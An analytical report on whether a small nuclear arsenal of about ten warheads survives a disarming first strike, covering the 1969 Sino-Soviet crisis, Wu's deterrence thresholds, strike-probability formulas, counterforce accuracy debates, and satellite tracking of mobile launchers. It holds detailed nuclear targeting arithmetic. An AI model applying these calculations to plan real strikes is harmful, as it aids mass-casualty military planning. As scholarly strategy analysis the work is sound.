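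The organisation behind China's weapons was in a worse state than the weapons themselves. China set up a strategic missile force, the Second Artillery, in July 1966, just as the Cultural Revolution threw the country into chaos. In July 1967 the military leadership chose General Xiang Shouzhi to command it but did not tell him, and he still did not know when his opponents denounced him 43 days later. Rival factions also fought inside the ministry that made the missiles. One factory produced only seven guidance platforms for long-range rockets between 1971 and 1977, then five in the first half of 1978, after the turmoil had ended.

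### The crisis of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri river, and killed 31 of them. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao Zedong meant to scare the Soviet Union out of bullying China, and that nuclear weapons had little to do with his decision. Moscow saw the ambush as aggression and struck back on the island on 15 March with tanks, aircraft and rocket artillery. It then offered talks while making nuclear threats.

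The early threats came through newspapers and radio. One Soviet broadcast in Mandarin asked whether Mao had nuclear-capable rockets and answered that he had "no such weapon". China had tested such a rocket more than two years earlier. The broadcast was propaganda and may not reflect what Soviet intelligence knew, but it gives little sign that the Soviet government feared Chinese retaliation.

China ignored these threats until the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August the CIA's director told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments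 similar questions. China immediately began to mobilise its border provinces and told people in its big cities to dig air-raid shelters. On 11 September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and they later agreed to hold formal talks.

The agreement made Chinese leaders more frightened. They suspected that the aircraft bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons, and most of the leadership left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the Second Artillery on alert, the only time China is known to have done this. His order included the DF-3 missiles, although none of them worked yet. The aircraft landed without incident, and talks began on 20 October.

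Gerson calls this a rare case of nuclear threats forcing a state to negotiate. China's few weapons did not prevent the coercion, and the alert could have made matters worse, because Moscow might have mistaken it for preparations to launch. But we also need to explain why the Soviet Union did not attack.

### What held the Soviet Union back

The Soviet Union may never have intended to attack. Wu says that Soviet leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons, while Gerson finds no evidence that they came close to doing so and thinks the threats were meant to get China to negotiate. Gerson thinks they may have given more serious thought to a conventional air strike on China's nuclear sites. Much of what historians know about the Soviet debate comes from the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge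 nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a massive attack would mean world war and that a few bombs would leave China able to fight on indefinitely.

China was counting on the objection that Ogarkov raised. Mao had told an Australian communist in November 1968 that China had too few nuclear weapons to count as a nuclear country and would have to fight with conventional ones. At the airport Zhou told Kosygin that an attack on the nuclear bases would mean war and that China would fight to the end, but he did not mention nuclear retaliation. According to Shevchenko, the Soviet leadership was terrified of millions of Chinese soldiers crossing the border, and the Trans-Siberian Railway and several major cities were within their reach. Fear of a long land war is the best-supported explanation for why the Soviet Union did not attack, because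 people on both sides talked about it at the time. It is also the least reassuring explanation for other small nuclear states, because China had 700 million people and a long border with its enemy, and a state with ten warheads may have neither.

Some American officials thought China's nuclear weapons influenced Soviet decisions. In August 1969 State Department analysts doubted that Moscow would try a disarming strike, partly because it could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and later CIA estimates mentioned the risk of nuclear retaliation. But these Americans were inferring what Soviet leaders ought to think. Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, recalled that the Soviet Union did not fear China's nuclear forces. He may have misremembered, but he was in a much better position than the Americans to know what the Soviet Union feared.

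A Chinese magazine gave a more dramatic explanation in 2010, claiming that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had warned the Soviet ambassador that the United States would answer an attack on China with nuclear strikes on more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds nothing in the American archives to support this. Davydov's lunch companion said only that Washington would view a major conflict with considerable concern and would want to keep out of it. Kissinger did want to lean towards China, but Kosygin had already been to Beijing by 29 September, when Kissinger urged Nixon to have officials deplore reports of a Soviet strike. The evidence for a firm American warning is very weak, though Soviet leaders may still have worried about driving China and the United States together.

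Another possibility is the nuclear taboo, the widely shared feeling that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable whatever the military advantage. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu considers the taboo an important part of China's own thinking. It may have influenced Soviet leaders too, but the objections Shevchenko attributes to Ogarkov were practical. The taboo also can't explain why the Soviet Union didn't bomb China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons.

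The CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* suggests more simply that China's border probes were too small to provoke a large-scale counterattack. This fits the earlier clashes better than it fits August 1969, when Soviet officials were openly asking about a strike.

### Lyle Goldstein's warning

In a 2003 article, the political scientist Lyle Goldstein (not Avery Goldstein, who wrote about China's deterrent) used the 1969 crisis to test whether new arsenals deter attack. According to Wu's summary, he concluded that a large imbalance between two nuclear states is unstable because the stronger one is tempted to start a preventive war before the threat grows. This contradicts Waltz, who thought even a crude force would deter an attacker.

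The 1969 evidence only partly supports Goldstein. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites despite China's handful of weapons. But the crisis began with a Chinese ambush, so it is hard to tell how much of the Soviet anger came from the nuclear imbalance. The American planning of 1963 supports him better, since Kennedy began considering an attack without a border clash. In both cases, though, the stronger state was tempted to attack but held back for reasons other than the weaker state's bombs. A weaker state with less territory, fewer people or a less cautious enemy might be attacked.

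Wu accepts Goldstein's argument for the early years, when he thinks the temptation to strike is high. He believes the temptation fades once the new force passes a threshold.

### Wu's two thresholds

Wu looks for the moment when leaders began to believe that China could retaliate, and then asks what had changed in the Chinese force. He reasons that whatever had changed must be what those leaders were looking for. He does this separately for China's rivals and for China. He does not try to calculate the probability of retaliation that would deter an attack.

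In August 1971 Kissinger still told colleagues that the United States had some ability to disarm China, but none to disarm the Soviet Union. By June 1974 American intelligence thought that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". Viktor Stefashin, a Russian colonel who studied China's forces, also thought they first became substantial in 1974. Wu attributes the change to the DF-3 missile, which began entering service in May 1971. Its fuel could be stored, so it did not need fixed facilities, and it could reach many more Soviet targets than the DF-2A.

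The missile was still a poor weapon. China had only about 25, and crews needed at least four hours to prepare one for launch, though they later cut this to two and a half. Wu infers from this that the rivals' threshold is surprisingly low. The missiles need only be mobile, able to reach the rival's homeland or overseas bases, and hidden with some effort.

Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to gain the same confidence, because they knew of weaknesses in their missile force that their rivals didn't know about. Until the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976, the Second Artillery could not launch missiles without technicians from the factories or test bases. Zhou had warned that it might become an "empty shell". Its troops carried out their first launch without outside help in March 1977, but in the early 1980s its commander noted that only one regiment had done this, with an old missile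 that was being phased out. Until about 1980, the force was also unable to operate its missiles for six months each year after its experienced soldiers left, which it called a hibernation period.

The Second Artillery went on combat duty in 1984, and Chinese leaders began to speak of being able to strike back. So their threshold included everything their rivals looked for, plus units that could launch the missiles themselves. It was still much lower than assured retaliation, which China was far from having in 1984, according to a later model in Wu's *Living with Uncertainty*.

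According to Wu, the ten-year gap arose because foreign intelligence could find evidence that a missile was in service but had great difficulty telling whether its crew could fire it. Analysts therefore assumed the worst case, that the crew could.

Wu's method has some weaknesses. He bases the Soviet half of the rivals' threshold on one officer's 1994 article because the internal Soviet estimates remain closed. The American estimate also attributed China's survivability to hardening, which Wu leaves out because he thinks it makes no sense for so weak a force. In the mid-1980s China both deployed two longer-range missiles and learned to launch on its own. Wu credits the launch training because the DF-3 could already reach much of the Soviet Union. That explanation is reasonable but hard to prove.

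The biggest problem is that a rival could believe China was able to retaliate and still not be deterred. Wu describes a crisis in 1969, before the threshold, but no comparable crisis after it. Relations between China and the United States had also improved greatly by 1974, which gave Moscow another reason for caution. The thresholds are good evidence of whether rivals believed China's arsenal could survive an attack, but much weaker evidence of what stopped them from attacking.

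### Bluff, concealment and better surveillance

Between about 1974 and 1984, China's rivals believed it had a working nuclear force, but very few of its missile regiments could launch without help from technicians. The technicians might have arrived in time if China had enough warning, but probably not after a surprise attack. This supports Waltz's claim that a force only has to appear able to survive. Chinese leaders boasted very little, so it was not exactly a bluff. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping described the country's atomic bombs as few and symbolic. China hid its missiles and said little about them, and its rivals cautiously assumed they could be used.

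A new nuclear state can't count on that caution. In the 1969 broadcast, the Soviet Union dismissed a missile that China really had. Rivals gave China the benefit of the doubt only after it had deployed dozens of mobile missiles, and a state with six missile trucks might never deploy that many.

American intelligence was also very poor by present standards. Satellites began photographing China in August 1960, but only occasionally at first, and the most important sites were so far inland that U-2 spy planes had difficulty reaching them. In August 1964, new satellite pictures showed that China had prepared a test site at Lop Nur. American analysts still thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year, but China carried one out seven weeks later. They had also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, and they could not work out where China had got it. Burr reports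 that it came from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts knew about but thought had not been running long enough to produce it.

An opponent with continuous surveillance and software to search the results would be much harder to fool. Launch training is repeated often and takes place largely outdoors, so years of images and intercepted messages could show that a regiment never exercised without factory engineers, or that it did nothing for half of every year. The attacker would then have less reason to make the assumption that had protected China, which was that every missile it saw was ready to fire.

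Missiles would also be harder to hide. Wu describes Chinese missile crews who stop and camouflage their vehicles when warned that a satellite is about to pass overhead, which works only if there are gaps between the satellites. He adds that Chinese missiles could be fired only from sites surveyed in advance, so an attacker that found all the sites would not need to find the trucks. China eventually built a network of tunnels to protect its missiles, which it completed in 1995 after more than ten years of work. But tunnel entrances are fixed targets, and a state that has just built its first weapons is unlikely to have that long.

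## Calculating the odds of a disarming strike

An attacker that wants to disarm a state with ten warheads can estimate its chance of success from a few inputs: how many weapons it has to destroy, how likely it is to destroy each one, how many surviving warheads its missile defences would stop, and whether it has overlooked any weapons. The calculation is easy, and analysts disagree mainly about what values to use.

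### The chance of destroying every weapon

Suppose the attacker has located every weapon and has the same probability, *p*, of destroying each one. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so that success or failure against one weapon has no bearing on the others. The chance of destroying all *n* weapons is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of destroying all = *p*ⁿ

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten weapons, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. At least one weapon would survive about two times in three. With a 99 percent chance against each weapon, the attacker would have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten, but only a 61 percent chance of destroying all of a fifty-weapon arsenal.

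| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An attacker that insisted on 95 percent confidence would need a *p* of about 99.5 percent against ten weapons and 99.9 percent against fifty.

If *p* is 90 percent, one of ten weapons survives on average. There is a 35 percent chance that none survives, a 39 percent chance that exactly one does, a 19 percent chance that two do, and a 7 percent chance that three or more do.

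In this formula *n* is the number of targets the attacker has to destroy separately, which may be smaller than the number of warheads. If all ten warheads are in one depot, *n* is 1, and an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying the depot has a 99 percent chance of disarming the state. Dispersing the warheads to ten hidden places raises *n* to 10. If it also lowers *p* to 90 percent, because the warheads are harder to find, the attacker's chance of disarming the state drops to 35 percent.

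### Adding missile defence and overlooked warheads

Let *q* be the chance that the attacker's defences stop a warhead that has survived the strike. A warhead gets through only if the strike and the defences both fail, so

chance that none gets through = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]ⁿ

If *p* and *q* are both 90 percent, each warhead has a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that none of the ten does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Interception helps the attacker as much as raising *p* from 90 to 99 percent would. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, expects defences to be most useful for intercepting the few weapons that survive a strike. The 90 percent interception rate is invented, though, and real defences may do much worse.

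The calculation also assumes that the victim fires every surviving missile and that they all work. If only 60 percent work, the chance that no missile gets through rises to 94 percent.

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker knows about every weapon. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a warhead missing from its list gets through. This would be the case if there were a 50 percent chance that the victim had such a warhead and fired it, and a 10 percent chance that it then got past the attacker's defences. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would fall from 90 percent to 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Better missiles would not remove this 5 percent risk, because the attacker does not know where to aim them.

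An even chance of one overlooked warhead is plausible, because target lists have been badly wrong before. Glaser and Fetter pointed out in *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) that the United States heavily bombed Iraq's suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites in 1991, but inspectors later found that most of the real sites had escaped attack. In 2003, after a dozen more years of intense scrutiny, American aircraft opened the war by dropping four one-ton bombs on what was thought to be a bunker containing Saddam Hussein, but according to news reports there was no bunker.

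With the invented values used earlier, a 14 percent risk of retaliation would deter an attacker that saw its rival as a nuisance, but not one that feared a worse war later.

### When the weapons share a fate

Independence is the formula's least realistic assumption. A new kind of camouflage that defeats the attacker's image software probably hides all the missile trucks. If the attacker has broken the code that crews use to report their positions, it can probably find every truck.

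In the extreme case, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten weapons and a 10 percent chance of destroying none. On average one weapon still survives, but the chance of complete success rises from 35 to 90 percent. If the attack fails, however, the victim has ten weapons left instead of one or two.

A milder example is probably more realistic. Suppose the attacker's tracking method works nine times out of ten, and *p* is about 97 percent when it does. One time in ten, the victim has found a way around it, and *p* is only 30 percent. The average chance of destroying each weapon is still 90 percent, but the chance of destroying all ten is now 64 percent. If the method fails, about seven weapons survive.

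Whether such correlation makes a strike more tempting depends on how much damage the attacker could bear. An attacker that considered the loss of a single city unacceptable would much prefer the correlated case, with its 10 percent risk of disaster, to the independent case, with its 65 percent risk. An attacker that could absorb one or two warheads but not ten might prefer the independent case.

Correlation is bad for the small state because its leaders may not know about it. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy. If an opponent works out how to find hidden weapons, the arsenal can go from very safe to completely vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner may not notice. The usual remedy is to mix different kinds of weapon. Press recommends having both mobile launchers and hardened targets, so that an attacker has to solve several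 problems at once. This is hard with ten warheads, but even keeping a few on aircraft and the rest on trucks would prevent one discovery from exposing them all.

The attacker also faces correlated risks. A design flaw in one type of warhead could affect every warhead of that type, and the attacker could not compensate by firing more of them.

### Accuracy and hardness

The value of *p* against a fixed target depends on how close the warhead lands and how strong the target is. A concrete silo or bunker can withstand a nuclear explosion unless it happens nearby. The distance within which the explosion destroys the target is the lethal radius, *R*. Analysts usually describe a missile's accuracy by its median miss distance, *C*, which they call the circular error probable. Half of all warheads land closer to the target than this, and half land farther away. A standard formula combines the two:

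chance of landing within the lethal radius = 1 − 0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*R*/*C*)²

If a warhead's median miss distance equals its lethal radius, it has a 50 percent chance of destroying the target. Halving the median miss distance raises that chance to 94 percent. The attacker then multiplies the result by the missile's reliability, which is the chance that nothing malfunctions.

Accuracy matters far more than explosive power. A warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its yield, so doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Press estimates that the miss distances of American ballistic missiles have roughly halved twice since 1985. At that accuracy, a warhead with about one sixty-fourth of the old yield would be as likely to destroy a hardened target.

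Lieber and Press used formulas of this kind to compare American missiles in 1985 and 2017. They assumed that 80 percent of missiles would work and that the target was a silo built to withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The chance that one warhead from a land-based Minuteman III would destroy the silo rose from 54 to 74 percent. The warhead was the same in both years, so the improvement came entirely from better guidance, which reportedly cut the median miss from 183 to 120 metres. The formula above gives both percentages if the lethal radius is about 230 metres.

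For submarine missiles, the chance rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017, partly because the 2017 figure is for the W88, a more powerful warhead than the W76 carried by the 1985 missile. The figure of about 90 percent mentioned earlier comes from the Belfer Center brief by the same two scholars, and is probably higher because it assumes greater reliability. A modern W88 that works almost never misses a silo, so its chance of success roughly equals its chance of working, and Lieber and Press think the true reliability of modern missiles is above 90 percent.

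Raising a warhead's chance of destroying its silo from 80 to 90 percent greatly improves the odds of destroying a whole force. With one warhead aimed at each of ten silos, the chance of destroying all ten rises from 11 to 35 percent. With two warheads aimed at each, it rises from 66 to 90 percent.

### Firing several warheads at each target

For most of the nuclear age, aiming more warheads at each target was a poor way to raise *p*, because incoming warheads could destroy each other, which planners call fratricide. According to Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the blast and radiation from one will destroy or deflect the next. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, the debris begins to form a dust cloud that is deadly to any warhead flying through it, and the heavier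 particles take about 20 minutes to settle. This left time for only two warheads, and if the first one missed, its dust protected the silo from a third or fourth.

The dust clouds that protected silos came from warheads that exploded in the wrong place. Warheads from accurate missiles rarely do this. A warhead that malfunctions does not usually explode near the target, so it raises no dust there. An attacker can therefore fire a third warhead at the same silo.

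Lieber and Press calculated how many of 200 hypothetical silos would survive an attack. In 1985, each silo had a 46 percent chance of surviving one Minuteman III warhead and a 21 percent chance of surviving two, so an attack with two per silo would have left 42 silos. They expected no silos to survive a modern attack with three W88 warheads on each. Two per silo would also be enough if the attacker could quickly reassign spare missiles to replace any that failed soon after launch. American crews have been able to retarget land-based missiles within minutes since the 1990s and sea-based missiles since the early 2000s, but Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans make full use of this.

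They also considered a new fuse that corrects for a warhead's error by changing the height of the explosion. With this fuse, two of the smaller W76 warheads aimed at each of the 200 silos would destroy all but one silo. They estimate that the fuse in effect triples the number of American submarine warheads that can threaten hard targets.

Even when the expected number of surviving silos rounds to zero, one may survive. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, a silo attacked with three warheads has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving. Across 200 silos, the expected number of survivors is 0.2, but there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. With ten silos, that chance is only 1 percent, so silos would give a small state's missiles very little protection.

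Few new nuclear states would build silos. The MIT researchers Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald objected in 2018 that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, so greater accuracy had limited strategic importance. China has since built hundreds of silos. Lieber and Press replied that many states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters, store weapons in reinforced bunkers and run their forces from hardened command posts. Their reply is convincing for a state that keeps its ten warheads in one depot.

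### Strikes that kill fewer people

A leader who could destroy an enemy's arsenal might still refuse to kill millions of civilians to do it. Most of those deaths would come from fallout, which forms when an explosion near the ground sucks up debris and makes it radioactive. A bomb that explodes high enough produces little fallout, but it can destroy a hard target from that height only if it is small and very accurate. Lieber and Press calculate that the largest weapon that can destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch while producing little fallout has a yield of 0.35 kilotons, about a fortieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. For a softer shelter of the kind that protects mobile missiles, the limit is 50 kilotons.

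They then used US Defense Department software to compare two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. The real locations of its weapons stores are not public, so they chose imaginary sites around the edges of the country.

| | High-yield attack | Low-yield attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 W88 warheads, 455 kilotons each | 20 B61 bombs, 0.3 kilotons each |
| Weapons per site | 2 | 4 |
| Height of explosion | At ground level | In the air |
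| Deaths | Millions across the Korean peninsula | Similar to a conventional campaign, if the sites are outside cities |

The difference in deaths is so large that it would remain even if the model were considerably wrong, and Lieber and Press say it holds regardless of wind direction. It is less certain that the attack would work. Each site had a better than 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but if the chance were exactly 95 percent for each, the chance of destroying all five would be only 77 percent. The low-yield option also relies on bombs dropped by aircraft, and the aircraft would have to reach every site before the crews there could react.

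Conventional weapons would cause even less political trouble, but their blast is small. The most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon, according to Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*. They conclude that a conventional weapon must hit a hardened target directly to destroy it, and that bad weather or jamming could easily make it miss. An attacker that has to destroy every target would want the wider margin for error of nuclear weapons.

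That margin helps less against a target that has moved. A one-kiloton explosion is a thousand times as powerful as a one-ton bomb, but Glaser and Fetter calculate that its radius of destruction is only five to ten times as large. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in ten minutes. To cover that distance with explosive power alone, the attacker would need high-yield weapons, and would lose the low-yield weapons' advantage of killing fewer people.

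### The dispute about submarines

Lieber and Press extended their argument from silos to mobile weapons, and this part has drawn the most criticism. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are vulnerable. Lieber and Press had relied partly on the Cold War, when better listening devices and data processing helped the US Navy find Soviet submarines, and had assumed that further progress would help hunters again. Snyder and Pelopidas reply that physics limits what better processing can achieve. An enemy's ability to track and destroy the whole American submarine force by sound would depend above all on the greatest distance at which it could hear a submarine, and Lieber and Press never estimated that distance.

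Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection from the physicist Alvin Saperstein in March 2018. They said that at times during the Cold War the United States had trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. New American submarines would also have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China developed over the next 30 to 40 years. This is a good reason not to assume that submarines will always be safe, but it does not provide the missing estimate. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik 2017) similarly says that the evidence shows how vulnerable submarines were and could become, but that secrecy hides how vulnerable they are now.

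The dispute is about a navy with some of the quietest submarines in the world. A state with ten warheads probably has no missile submarine, and its first one would probably be much noisier.

### Attacking a force on alert

In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled an American first strike on Russia, using the kind of model that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible. They chose Russia as the hardest case, and their results suggested that even its arsenal might not survive. In *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel objects that Lieber and Press were describing a surprise strike on forces that were not on alert. He notes that they later wrote more cautiously about a trend towards vulnerability, perhaps because Russia had begun to keep more of its missile submarines at sea and more mobile missiles in the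 field.

A force's level of alert also makes a great difference in calculations for China. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) simulates a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each case. He assumed that in a crisis China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites, which gives the attacker chances to detect them in the garrison, on the road and at the site.

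CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, applies Wu's model to an American strike on China's forces in 2025 and 2035. The results were:

- **Silos in 2025:** none survive.
- **Silos in 2035:** two or three missiles survive at most, even if China fills its new silo fields and keeps half of the missiles fitted with warheads in peacetime.
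- **Mobile missiles on normal alert:** very few survive, because the garrisons are easy to find and destroy.
- **Mobile missiles on high alert in the 2030s:** at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them.

The strike on a force at high alert would not disarm China, which could still devastate many American cities. It might look more successful as a way to limit damage. Glaser and Fetter's *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) cites an estimate that 40 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth of the American population, roughly the Cold War standard for assured destruction. Thirty Chinese warheads of 425 kilotons each would fall short of that standard. The United States might also use future missile defences against an attack of that size.

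Even so, CSIS advises against trying to exploit the advantage. The United States would have to hold perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and the strike would use up too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could help, but they cannot reach silos deep inside China, and a war might already have depleted them. An AI-leading state attacking an arsenal of ten warheads would not face this shortage, because aiming three weapons at each of ten real launchers and ten dummies would take only 60.

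The recalculation takes its detection probabilities from Wu's study, so the two sets of Chinese results are not independent. If Wu overestimated how easily the United States could find a launcher, the later figures for mobile missiles are too low as well. Glaser and Fetter thought that mobile missiles could eventually eliminate America's ability to limit damage, depending on how China operated the missiles and whether the United States built systems that could reliably find them.

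Wu concludes from his model that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. That is a reasonable description of Chinese policy, but the model leaves out what the Soviet Union or the United States stood to gain by attacking.

### The input that matters most for ten weapons

Lieber and Press acknowledge that their model omits factors including the skill of the attacking forces, the accuracy of their intelligence and the victim's ability to launch on warning. If the victim launches its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, the value of *p* is irrelevant. Von Hippel adds that publicising such calculations can make war more likely, because a government that believes a surprise strike is possible is more likely to believe a false alarm.

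For a state with ten mobile weapons, the most important omission is the attacker's intelligence. The probability *p* has two parts: the chance that the attacker knows where a weapon is when its warheads arrive, and the chance that it destroys a weapon it has located. The table multiplies them, assuming that one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a located weapon, two have a 96 percent chance and three have a 99.2 percent chance. The last column assumes that the attacker's defences stop 90 percent of the warheads that survive the strike.

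| Chance of locating each weapon | Warheads fired at each | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance that none gets through the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10% | 81% |
| 99% | 2 | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 3 | 83% | 98% |
| 90% | 3 | 32% | 90% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% | 73% |
| 50% | 3 | 0.1% | 60% |

If the attacker can locate nearly every launcher, firing more warheads greatly improves its chances. If it has only a 90 percent chance of locating each one, even warheads that never fail would destroy all ten just 35 percent of the time. An AI-leading state with plenty of accurate missiles can gain little more from the second part of *p*, the chance of destroying a launcher it has located, so its chance of disarming ten dispersed launchers depends mainly on finding them. Missile defences could make up for some of the launchers it misses, if they actually stopped nine warheads out of ten and did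 not all fail for the same reason.

Analysts know least about this input. Lieber and Press call intelligence about mobile targets the biggest remaining obstacle to a disarming strike. They think better sensors have probably done more than better accuracy to make nuclear forces vulnerable, but they find this harder to demonstrate with public information. Their one detailed example is North Korea, and as Ludvik points out, they admit in a footnote that its results do not apply directly to countries as big as Russia or China. A new nuclear state with a large territory would be harder to search than North Korea, even if it had the same number of launchers. Carr and MacDonald add that Lieber and Press list many improvements in finding nuclear forces but none in hiding them.

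Press concedes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the current balance precisely, though he is confident that it is shifting in favour of the side hunting for launchers. The people in those offices cannot be certain either because, as Loss explained, they cannot prove that their methods work without using them on a real opponent. Suppose they think they are equally likely to locate 99 percent of the launchers or only 70 percent. With three warheads aimed at each launcher, the chance of destroying all ten would be 83 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second, for an average of about 43 percent.

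## Finding mobile launchers, aircraft and stored warheads

An attacker with plenty of accurate missiles can destroy nearly anything it can locate, so a state with ten warheads and six missile trucks has to rely mainly on hiding them. To hit a truck, the attacker has to know where it will be when the missile arrives, so a sighting becomes less useful once the truck drives off.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

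Suppose a satellite photographs a missile truck that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. Three minutes later, the truck could be anywhere within two kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 13 square kilometres. After 15 minutes, it could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time since the photograph.

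Heavy trucks mostly stay on roads, which reduces the area an attacker has to cover. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimated how many warheads the United States would need to cover every stretch of road that one of China's DF-31 launchers could reach. China had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of land. A 100-kiloton warhead could destroy a launcher almost three kilometres away, so each warhead covered nearly six kilometres of road. The table applies this method to a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour.

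| Age of the sighting when the warheads arrive | Area the truck could be in | Road in that area | Warheads needed for one truck | Warheads needed for six trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 13 km² | 2 km | 1 | 6 |
| 15 minutes | 314 km² | 53 km | about 9 | about 56 |
| 30 minutes | 1,257 km² | 214 km | about 37 | about 220 |
| 60 minutes | 5,027 km² | 855 km | about 149 | about 890 |

Li assumed that a missile fired from a submarine would take 14 minutes to arrive, and found that the United States would need 8 warheads for each launcher in areas of average road density, or 16 where roads were dense. Destroying 20 launchers would take a few hundred warheads, and the United States had 1,632 of that type deployed. He concluded that movement alone would not save the Chinese missiles if the United States knew where they were when it fired. Six trucks would be even easier to destroy. But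 the attacker would have to set off dozens of nuclear weapons over inhabited countryside. To use conventional weapons instead, it would have to follow each truck until impact.

The sighting ages while the attacker recognises the truck, decides to attack, aims the missile and flies it to the target. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 American analysis that found better procedures could cut the time needed to re-aim ten land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes. Correcting the aim in flight would help, but Press explains that American designers generally avoid making nuclear weapons depend on outside signals, because an enemy could falsify the signals or use the receiver to attack the weapon itself. A drone circling overhead with its own missile avoids most of these delays, if it can stay there.

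Terrain can further reduce the area to search. Long and Green note that the Soviet SS-25 missile and its launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads could carry them, and in rough country the launcher might not be able to leave the road. It also travelled with a command vehicle, a supply truck with a field kitchen, a fuel tanker and at least one guard vehicle, and a convoy is easier to spot than a single truck.

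A state can move a smaller missile to more places. Li estimates that the DF-31 and its launcher together weigh about 56 tonnes, close to the legal limit for Chinese lorries, and suspects that China accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead so that the missile could travel on ordinary roads. A new nuclear state's first missiles may well be short-range and even lighter.

### Watching from space

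Optical satellites take detailed pictures, but only in daylight and without much cloud. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that these conditions hold for about 30 percent of hours over land. It also found, from a year of hourly weather records, that four American bomber and submarine bases were all visible at once less than 1 percent of the time. Weather gives much less protection to a state with one garrison and one depot, because a single break in the clouds can expose both sites.

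Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path into a detailed picture. Moving-target radar detects vehicles moving towards or away from the satellite because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. The attacker needs both, because moving-target radar is best for finding moving trucks but misses parked ones, which show up only in the picture.

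The difficulty is having a satellite overhead often enough. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of a system of 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

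Radar satellites have since become much smaller and cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 by 2024, at $5–10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have covered, so matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones and cost nearly as much. But a hundred satellites spread around their orbits would pass over any given road far more often than one would, and a search for six trucks in a small country requires those frequent passes.

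Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale writes that the United States is developing radar satellites that detect moving targets, to replace its older radar aircraft, and plans the first launches for 2028. The blogger thinks a system that continuously tracks trucks across a whole country is possible without any lead in AI.

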